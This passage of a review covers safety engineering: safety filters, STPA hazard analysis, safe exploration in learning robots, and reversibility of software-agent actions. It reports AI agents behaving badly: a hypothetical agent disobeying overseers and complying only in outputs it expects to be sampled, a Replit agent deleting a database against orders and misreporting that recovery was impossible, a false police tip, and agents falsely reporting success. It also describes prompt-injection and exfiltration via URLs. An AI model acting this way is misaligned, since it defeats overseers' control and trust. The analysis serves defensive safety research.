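But adding c to each step does not guarantee that a safe command exists. With γ = 0.1 and c = 1 m, full braking at 20 m/s just meets the condition at 35 m from the wall. A tenth of a second later, no command meets it, because the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s with the weaker brakes. The engineers still have to recompute the recoverable set for those brakes.

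Data also come only from conditions the machine has already met. Braking gently at 2 m/s² shows that the road has enough grip for that deceleration, but not whether it has enough for 8 m/s². The car has to brake at the limit to find it, and the limit may be different at the next puddle.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) compares worst-case and adaptive controllers in experiments with obstacles and disturbances. The worst-case controller was overly conservative and generally kept the greatest distance from the obstacles. An adaptive controller did better when carefully tuned, but it had significant safety violations when it wasn't, and it also failed when the disturbance changed over time. The paper's own learned controller stayed close to the obstacles under changing disturbances, with no observed violations. This result is encouraging, but finding no violations in a set of experiments is weaker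 than a guarantee for every disturbance within a stated bound.

### Wrong sensing

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that barrier functions require exact knowledge of the machine's state, which real sensors rarely provide. Suppose the car's distance reading may be off by 2 m and its speed reading by 1 m/s. At a measured 20 m/s on a dry road, the filter has to allow for a true speed of 21 m/s and a wall 2 m closer than measured. It must therefore start braking when the measured distance is 29.6 m instead of 25 m. More than half of the extra distance comes from the speed error, and that part grows with speed.

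In experiments with a real ground robot, *ORN-CBF* (2025) found that the safety value occasionally dipped slightly below zero because of noise and model error, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented collisions. Engineers often don't know how large the sensor errors are, and Nanayakkara and colleagues add a correction to the barrier condition that can be designed without this information. Still, no method can guarantee a fixed clearance against errors of unlimited size, since a reading that could be off by any amount contains no information.

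Sensor errors and model errors can also have the same cause. When a wheel starts to lock on a wet road, it turns more slowly than the car moves, so a speed estimate from the wheels is too low just when the brakes are least effective. Engineers who treat the two errors as independent will underestimate how often they occur together.

### A hazard missing from the constraints

Even a perfect model and perfect sensors protect only against the hazards in the constraint set. Suppose the road is dry and the filter brakes fully 25 m from the wall, so the car stops just short of it. Another car is following 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react before braking equally hard. That car needs 55 m to stop but has only 45 m, so it hits the first. The filter's value function did not reflect this danger because it measured only the distance to the wall.

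If the engineers add the car behind to the constraints, the first car may brake at no more than 5.7 m/s² and must start braking 35 m from the wall. At 25 m, it could still avoid the wall by braking hard or avoid the car behind by not braking, but no command avoids both collisions. Engineers therefore have to recompute the recoverable set with all the constraints together when they add a missing hazard, rather than check that hazard separately.

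### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Many cars warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically if the driver does not respond. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analyses one such system, which resets when the driver brakes. Suppose the warning sounds 25 m from a wall on a dry road, and the driver brakes at once but at only 4 m/s². If the system counts this as a response and does not brake, the car hits the wall at 14 m/s. This happens even though the warning, the brakes and the reset all worked as designed and the driver responded to the warning.

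The robotaxis that blocked San Francisco's streets and the cutout switches that left the 737 MAX's pilots without electric trim also worked as designed.

Traditional hazard analysis methods are poorly suited to such accidents because they are most useful when something has failed. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with each component, lists the ways it could fail and follows the effects up through the system.

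Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed a different account of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep it within its safety constraints, whether or not a part has broken. The controllers include people and organisations as well as software. A driver controls a car, managers control the engineers who design it, and a regulator controls the company. Each controller relies on a model of what it controls, called a process model, which may be wrong or out of date.

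*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) reports Leveson's observation that controls often weaken gradually. An organisation that has had no accidents for years may become complacent, and eventually some ordinary event exposes several weaknesses at once. Leveson therefore advises investigators to ask what allowed the controls to weaken, instead of only preventing the event that triggered the accident.

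### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method of hazard analysis that goes with STAMP. It has four steps, which the braking system can illustrate:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the car coming too close to a wall or another vehicle.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what and which feedback each controller receives. Here it includes the driver, the collision software, the brakes and the sensors.
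3. They go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They look for causal scenarios that could explain each unsafe action.

In the third step, the analysts consider an action that a controller withholds, gives when it should not, gives at the wrong time or maintains for the wrong duration. For a command to brake fully from 20 m/s, 25 m from a wall on a dry road, the results might be:

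| The brake command | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The software never sends it | The car hits the wall at 20 m/s |
| Given when unsafe | There is no wall, but the software detects one while a car follows 20 m behind | The following car runs into it |
| Mistimed | It comes half a second late | The car hits the wall at nearly 13 m/s |
| Stopped too soon | The brakes release after two seconds | The car hits the wall at 4 m/s |
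| Held too long | The car stays stopped after the obstacle has gone | The car blocks the lane |

A command could be late because the camera detects the wall too late, the software uses the dry-road value of b on a wet road, or the car's network delays the signal. The driver's light touch on the pedal might also have reset the system. The analysis thus covers wrong models and wrong sensing as well as interactions. Analysts turn the results into requirements, for example that the system must keep braking if the driver brakes too weakly. Engineers can then add the new hazards to the constraints of a safety filter.

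### Loss of control of AI systems

Barrett and colleagues apply this approach to AI systems that people might lose control of. They study a simple loop in which human overseers control a process that contains an AI. For each part of the loop, they list ways the AI's characteristics could lead to a loss of control, and they turn the list into prompts for other analysts. They expect actions with the wrong timing or duration to be particularly difficult, because an AI may act much faster than its overseers.

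The main example is an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats for human analysts. The overseers order the agent to flag every conversation that contains a certain term. The agent works out that this would produce more false alarms than the analysts could handle, so it does not comply. The overseers notice the missing flags and may force the change through, which would make a real threat more likely to go unnoticed.

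Testing the agent alone would probably not reveal this danger, because the danger depends on how much the analysts can read. The overseers are correcting an agent that disobeyed. In another scenario, the agent predicts which outputs the overseers will sample and complies only in those. Overseers who see only a missing flag cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding an overload or pursuing its own goals, so they need better feedback before they can choose a safe command.

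The study did not apply a component-level method to the same system, so it shows what kind of scenario STPA can produce, but not how many of these scenarios other methods would miss. Barrett and colleagues also leave out groups of interacting AI agents and systems that modify themselves, and they consider it an open question whether the framework applies to superintelligent AI.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. One of the unsafe control actions it identifies is a command to stop the agent that is correct but arrives after the agent has done damage. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the approval may have taken too long. As in an aircraft's recovery, the time needed to detect the danger, decide and act has to be shorter than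 the time left before harm.

One analysis combines System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with two related methods. It finds that companies' safety frameworks, as described in public documents, identify someone who may expand an AI's deployment but nobody who may restrict it. It does not conclude that companies lack such a person. It also describes how several safeguards could weaken together through small changes that each seem reasonable, such as granting exceptions or switching off alarms that never find anything. Testing the AI model alone would not reveal either problem.

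Software may be able to enforce some of the resulting requirements. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to identify hazards in how language-model agents use tools, and preventing those hazards by controlling the flow of information.

### Missing probabilities and the analysts' judgement

STPA produces a list of hazards and scenarios without estimating how likely they are. This is a serious gap for a team that can fix only some of them. Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA, unlike STPA, includes a ranking step. In their version of FMEA, analysts rate severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiply the three ratings. This ranking can mislead, because a catastrophic fault rated 5, 1 and 1 scores 5, while a minor fault rated 2, 2 and 2 scores 8.

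*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis, which, like a worst-case bound on braking, does not need probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues argue that nobody has the data to estimate them for AI anyway, since no catastrophic loss of control has yet occurred, and that invented numbers would give a false impression of precision. A rival method, described in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, also lacks data on software failures and depends heavily on expert judgement. These arguments justify leaving probabilities out, but a team still has to decide what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues leave that to companies with access to their own incident records.

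They also accept that different analysts would probably find different hazards, but say the method at least lets others inspect the analysts' judgements. Such inspection is useful in the collision-avoidance study, where Sulaman and colleagues rated an incorrect reset signal as negligible, reasoning that automatic braking would still prevent a collision. An analyst who assumed that the reset cancels automatic braking would rate the error much higher.

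Language models can suggest scenarios that people overlook, and Carlucci and colleagues used them for this. But the tools need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA and identifies hazards such as sending out a report before anyone has resolved its errors.

The best-controlled comparison among these studies is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Its participants were 21 students, divided into three groups. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance).

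| Method | Average share of the requirements found | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 min |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 min |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 min |

STPA took the longest but still produced the most requirements per minute. The second column shows each method's share of all the requirements the students reported, so the shares add up to 100%. They show which method produced the most requirements, not how many of the real hazards it found. The experiment also produced only nine group reports, three for each method.

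Experienced analysts may see a smaller difference. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for the collision-avoidance system. FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, and STPA found nine or eleven that FMEA missed (the paper gives both counts). STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, and it was the only method to find interaction hazards that the other missed. Neither analysis found a hazard from human error, even though the driver is part of the system. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, another established method for software-intensive systems.

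In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried four methods in one-day workshops with eight or nine people from the industry and found that none was effective alone. STPA was useful for finding gaps in the design of control systems, while a simpler method was easier to use and better for a broad first look. The agenda put STPA last each day, after participants had analysed the same scenario three times, so their ratings of it may partly reflect fatigue or repetition. Hassall and colleagues recommend combining parts of several methods, for example using STPA to identify unsafe control actions and an FMEA-style step to rank them.

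## How can a learning system avoid states it cannot leave?

Engineers can build a safety filter when they know a machine's hazards well enough to model them. A system that learns by trial and error often starts without such a model, and may discover that a state is a trap only by entering it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its reward. To find better actions, it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know.

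Suppose the car learns this way and receives a penalty only when it hits the wall. By then the crash may have been unavoidable for more than a second, so the program has to trace the penalty back to a speed it chose earlier. It can learn to do this by crashing thousands of times in a simulator, but a real car may be wrecked in the first crash.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration methods of the time assumed a learner could eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot return to flight after a crash. A novice pilot of a model helicopter therefore flies low enough at first that shutting it down still lands it safely.

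Their rule gives the program a home state and a safety level δ, and assumes that someone may recall it at a random moment. The program may follow an exploration policy only if

P(it gets home from wherever it is when recalled) ≥ δ.

This probability includes the program's uncertainty about the world, and a single return policy has to achieve it. Suppose one of two roads leads home, the other is a dead end, and the program has no information about which is which. A way back certainly exists, but the program has only a 50% chance of taking it.

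Finding out whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel substituted a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, at the price of rejecting some safe routes. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The table shows how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy:

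| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without a required probability of getting home, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned the least. With the required probability set at 0.70, it learned almost five times as much as at 0.98, but this setting allowed a 30% chance of never getting home.

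A learning system needs to check that each step is safe, as well as that it can get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared several exploration rules on a smaller patch of Mars. A rover that didn't check for a way back soon had no safe path to its next target. Another rover considered only reachability and treated every place as reachable. A method that checked both safety and reachability explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

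### Learning the way back

The Mars rover had height data from orbit. A robot arm learning to push objects around a table may have nothing comparable, so Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, proposed learning the way back along with the task. Their system alternates between a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which tries to restore the starting position. It also learns Q_reset(s, a), the reward it expects the reset policy to earn after action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this is the estimated chance of getting back. The system carries out the forward policy's action only if

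Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min,

and otherwise hands over to the reset policy. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person has to put everything back, which the researchers call a hard reset.

All the experiments took place in simulation. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening the task. A robot arm that pushed a puck performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, with half the hard resets. A runner on a clifftop needed about a tenth as many hard resets and also earned more reward, probably because it spent less time stuck after a fall.

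Too much caution can prevent learning. The system trains several networks to estimate Q_reset and can act on the most pessimistic estimate. When it did this with a high Q_min, it explored too little to solve the grid world.

Returning to the start is also more than safety requires, since a car without a reverse gear may still be able to stop. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, therefore trained a recovery policy that only has to reach a nearby safe state, while a separate task policy pursues the reward. A network called a safety critic estimates the risk of breaking a constraint:

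Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the state breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor. The recovery policy acts whenever Q_risk exceeds a threshold ε. The design resembles Simplex, but it uses a learned estimate of risk in place of the safety value function, and nobody has proved that the backup works.

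The discount makes the threshold hard to choose. Suppose γ is 0.95 per step of 0.1 s, and the car has just passed the last point from which full braking could prevent a crash. At 20 m/s, the crash comes after about 2.5 s of braking, and the discounted risk is 0.28. At 30 m/s, it comes after about 3.75 s, and the discounted risk is 0.15. The risk exceeds a threshold of 0.2 at the lower speed but not at the higher one, although the crash is certain in both cases.

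Thananjeyan and colleagues measured successes per violation. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times better on a da Vinci surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images, though the physical comparison had only three runs per method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. The researchers find this encouraging because the system could call a human at that point instead. But it also means that the recovery often came too late or did not work, even though the system had detected the danger.

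When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the task policy still has to learn that its proposed action was bad. Recovery RL therefore records the outcome as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the system rarely completed the task. This is consistent with the Neural Simplex experiment, where networks trained on the backup controller's commands kept proposing commands that would have led to unrecoverable states.

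Relabelling does not suit some widely used learning algorithms, which assume that the policy they are improving chose all the recorded actions. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) leave the recovery policy's actions out of the update but still count the reward from the whole run. Given a ready-made recovery controller, their method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than standard training on three simulated robots. On the second robot, a four-legged one called Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. The method still reached the target performance in all ten runs, while none of five alternatives reached it in any. The researchers do not claim that the method is practical on real hardware.

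### Inferring irreversibility from the order of events

A cup may go from whole to broken, but not back. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used such regularities to estimate reversibility without a reset policy or examples labelled as violations. They trained a network on pairs of observations from the same run to predict which came first. Let ψ(x, x′) be the predicted probability that x comes before x′. If the system moves freely between the two, ψ is near 0.5. The method treats the step from x to x′ as irreversible if

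ψ(x, x′) > β,

where β is a threshold close to 1 for strictly irreversible steps. One version subtracts a penalty from the reward for such steps. A stricter version estimates the reversibility of each action in advance and rejects those that are too hard to undo.

A program trained only on the penalty, with no reward for the task, learned to balance a pole on a cart for the maximum of 200 steps. Another program learned to solve all 1,000 levels in a set of Sokoban puzzles, where a player pushes boxes that can easily get stuck. In a world where stepping on grass spoils it, the stricter version learned to reach its goal without spoiling any. However, it had first learned about reversibility from recorded runs of a random policy, and grass was presumably spoiled during those runs.

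The order of events can also reflect habit. If a robot always charges before it cleans, the order is as regular as that of a cup being whole before it is broken, although the robot could easily go back to its charger. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by learning from policies that change during training and act partly at random. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises their method for using a fixed time window, which misses returns that take longer, and a single threshold for every situation. It proposes estimating reversibility from experience over an adjustable number of steps and adding an explicit rollback. The rollback helps only where something, such as a simulator, can restore the earlier state.

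A robot that recognises an irreversible state can also ask for help. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise these states, so that a person does not have to watch for the robot getting stuck.

### Keeping other states within reach

A robot can keep its own way home open and still leave a trail of broken vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty for making other states harder to reach. Let R(s; y) be 1 if state y is reachable from s and 0 if it is not. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s₀:

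d = average over all states y of max{ R(s₀; y) − R(s; y), 0 }.

The program then maximises its task reward minus w · d, where w is a weight.

Consider a box in the centre of a room of three by three squares. A robot can push the box but not pull it. From the centre, it can push the box to any of the nine squares. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, and a box in a corner can't move at all. Counting only the box's position gives:

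| Position of the box | Positions still reachable | Is the centre unreachable? | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of a wall | 3 | 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the original state is still reachable, is the same whether the box is pushed against a wall or into a corner. In a similar grid world, programs trained with that penalty took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner. Those trained with relative reachability took a slightly longer path that left the box movable.

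The choice of baseline matters too. If it is the starting state, the program has an incentive to prevent changes that others make. In one test it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the program never acted, the program may undo its own work. One program earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the program had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the effects of each action, including later ones, with the effects of doing nothing for that one step. But for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so spilling coffee in the car would bring no penalty by comparison.

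A penalty with weight w still permits an irreversible action if the reward is large enough. A strict ban would rule out even making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. In the experiments, the researchers chose w using a hidden score that measured whether the program had behaved as they wanted. Designers would seldom have such a score outside a test. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. Even the car and wall example, with 10,000 grid points, has 100 million pairs.

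### Unfamiliar states on real robots

In Recovery RL's physical test, the robot only had to avoid touching obstacles, but newer filters also handle accidents that are harder to model. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes a safety value function from camera images inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The resulting filter kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, without any demonstrations of how to recover. But *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can predict harmless outcomes in situations missing from its training data, causing the filter to allow dangerous actions.

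A filter can treat its own ignorance as a reason to intervene. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, start the recovery policy when the estimated risk is high or when the estimate has too little data behind it. They trained a robot arm to insert a USB plug in three sessions of three hours per method:

| When the recovery policy acts | Unsafe events per session | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
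| Never | 56 | 71% |
| When a standard critic estimates high risk | 35 | 68% |
| When risk or uncertainty is high | 15 | 83% |

This is a large improvement, and the safer robot also learned the task better. But 15 events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes, and the method offers no guarantee. When the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the critic detected 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82%.

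SEVI also needed recorded failures and 200 recoveries that people demonstrated by remote control. Eysenbach and colleagues had already acknowledged that their system cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. With Recovery RL, many of these failures happen under supervision. For one simulated task, its training data contained 20,000 recorded steps, including violations, although 1,000 steps were enough for good results.

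Other robots learn from accidents. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes one that swung its base into a cabinet while turning. Afterward, its software checked the area that each movement of the base would sweep. Learning from accidents is acceptable when the damage is as minor as a dented cabinet. When the first failure would be fatal, the system must get its information another way, as the Mars rover did by measuring slopes from a distance.

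### Practising without putting everything back

Some recent robots practise without returning to a starting state. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that restoring a disordered scene can be harder than the original task. Their robot looks at the scene left by its last attempt, works out which tasks from a fixed list are possible, and favours those it has recently done badly. After it puts a cube into a bowl, for example, it can practise taking the cube out. In one six-hour run it made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times. Its success rate on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%.

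When a reset is necessary, software can sometimes write the reset routine so that the robot doesn't have to learn it by trial and error. *ENPIRE* (2026) uses coding agents (AI systems that write programs) to produce long reset routines for real robots. In one routine, the robot finds a graphics card in a computer, pulls it out and sets it down for the next attempt, checking for failures and retrying.

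It is less clear when a robot should stop trying and call a person. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small arm with one policy that puts a cube into a tray and another that takes it out. They compared two rules. Under the first, the arm kept trying while the cube was within reach. Under the second, it also called for help after two failures in a row, much like the limit in Leave No Trace. Over 51 minutes of robot time, the arm succeeded in 79% of attempts under the first rule and 66% under the second, which needed twice as much help per success. With only five sessions, chance may explain much of the difference. But one reason the limit did not help is that a failure was little evidence that the arm was stuck. In the logs, the attempt after a failed placement succeeded 8 times out of 13. People spent most of the extra time on cubes that the arm had knocked out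 of reach.

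## Which actions of software agents can be undone?

When a robot arm knocks a cube out of reach, a person can put it back. A software agent is a language model that works through tools such as a file editor, a database or an email service. Its owner can correct some of its mistakes by restoring saved copies, but a copy restores only what it contains. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong customer, the customer will still have read it even if the owner restores every file on the computer.

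### Three conditions for restoring the earlier state

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration, all of which must hold:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, such as a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever wants to undo the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

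Suppose an agent managing an online shop mistakenly changes a price from 100 euros to 10. If it notices the error before anyone visits the page, it can restore the old price and nothing is lost. Once a customer has ordered at 10 euros, the agent can still correct the page, but the order remains.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried the platform's rollback function and recovered it. The platform had kept the earlier state and Lemkin had the authority to restore it, so the agent was wrong about what could be undone. Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones, which makes it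 harder for an agent to repeat this mistake.

A year later, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The site's screening, which Anthropic did not control, had kept the harm small. If a detective had followed up the tip, deleting it would not have recovered the time spent.

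Deleting the database was more destructive than sending the false tip, but Lemkin could reverse the deletion. The tip did little damage, although no one could recall it once it arrived. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility and severity as separate questions, and an operator has to consider both.

### Compensation and sagas

When restoration is impossible, a later action may make up for the effect, which is called compensation. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge, but the customer was still without the money for a few days.

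The idea of building software around compensation comes from databases. A database can group several changes into a transaction and hide them from other users until all of them have succeeded. If one fails, it discards the others, and nobody has seen them. To hide the changes, however, the database usually has to lock the records involved, and a transaction that lasts for hours may block everybody else. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into short steps, which together they called a saga. Each step takes effect at once and has a compensating step. If the saga fails after step k, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

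T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

An agent arranging a trip might book a flight and a hotel, find no rental car, and then have to cancel the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may have to pay a cancellation fee, and another passenger may have missed the last seat in the meantime. Some steps, such as sending an email, have no real compensating step, so it makes sense to leave them until everything else has succeeded. SagaLLM, a 2025 system that Waghmare and Sufi cite, applies compensation to plans that several language-model agents carry out together.

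### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. They drafted a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools:

| Class | Can the action be undone? | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 |
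| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | It can be compensated at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Only with another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | No | Never act without approval | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in the last class. A tool's class can also depend on the agent's request, since the same database tool may read a record or delete it. The classifier therefore applies rules to the details of each request and puts unrecognised tools in R4.

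These labels are drafts written with the help of AI, and they were only weakly checked. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and were higher, meaning harder to undo, for 67. He is a co-author, and for 139 of the tools he approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the 51% match does not measure accuracy or agreement between independent experts. It does suggest that the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1 in the registry, but Sufi rated only two tools R1. Some differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might observe a change.

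### How the classes affect approvals

To test the classes as a safeguard, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often a guard would have paused to ask a person. In 949 of the runs, somebody had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the attack to a particular action. They compared several rules:

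| When the agent must ask | Attack actions flagged, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before anything that writes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| When the reversibility guard requires it | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard flagged 11 more attacks than the simple rule about writing, with only nine more requests, but all 11 depend on how it treats web visits (last row). An agent can send data out by putting it in the address of a web page, even though opening the page looks like reading. So once the agent has read any data, the guard treats a web request as a possible disclosure unless the destination is on an approved list.

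That is a sensible precaution, but it has little to do with the five classes. A rule that covered both writes and web requests would presumably have flagged the same attacks. Flagging an action also doesn't guarantee that it is prevented, because the person asked might approve it.

The number of approval requests is a problem for both rules. In the harmless runs, the guard would have interrupted about one in five of the agent's actions. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. F-16 pilots switched off warnings that came too often, and people who face this many requests may approve them without reading.

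### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

An agent's mistake may go unnoticed while other people continue to work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file, and each gave the same result on all four versions of the file:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
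| Nobody changes the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

They found the same problem in Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of their code. After a colleague saved a new version on top of the agent's, the documented undo command removed the colleague's version from the history and kept the agent's. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have passed.

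It can be possible to undo an agent's edit fully right after the agent makes it, but only partly an hour later. A safe undo has to check for changes made since the edit and sometimes leave the decision to a person. The tests made one change at a time, and the check would be harder if two people were writing at the same time.

### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Many agent programs save checkpoints of the agent's memory so that the agent can return to an earlier point after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the agent has already done in other systems. If the checkpoint was saved before a payment, the restored agent has no memory of making that payment and may pay again.

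Ordinary software avoids carrying out a request twice by attaching an idempotency key, a unique label, to it. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result without repeating the action. This works because an ordinary program retries with exactly the same request, but a language model writes the request anew and may give it a different key.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers 500 dollars to Bob and then contacts a service that Bob controls. The service sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent. Once restored, the agent repeats the transfer under a new label, so Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total. In a simulation, all ten restored agents repeated such a transfer, while none of the ten agents that ran without a restore did. A restored agent may also reuse a manager's one-time approval, for example to delete a second customer's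 data. Reusing the approval worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the server also recorded that it had been used.

Agents can duplicate an action without any restore, simply because a reply gets lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated tasks with faults such as timeouts. The strongest models usually checked whether a request had taken effect before they repeated it. The table shows how often they still duplicated an action:

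| What happened to the first request | Tasks with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent checked | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Better checking cannot solve the second case. Suppose a payment request times out. It may be lost for good or only delayed, and the agent can't tell which unless the request arrives. An agent that would resend a lost request within ten minutes will also resend one that is still delayed at that point, and the payment will then be made twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When delays varied widely, even waiting an hour per task worked less well than idempotency keys.

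When a key was available for every action that writes data, the share of tasks with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first request or changed it for the second. When software outside the model attached the keys instead, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once rose to 99%. Agents' own reports are unreliable here too, since they reported success in 90% of the tasks with a duplicate.

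Zheng and colleagues propose a log, kept outside the agent, of every action that cannot be undone. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent receives the recorded reply instead of repeating the action. If it differs, for example because it names another recipient, the system blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not yet built this system, and the comparing model could make mistakes or be compromised by an attack. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) defines, in a form that a computer can check, what a correct restart must guarantee, tests five agent frameworks against this definition, and provides a fix. It also describes a system called Crab, which gives a restored agent stored replies so that it does not repeat completed actions.

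Such protection is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

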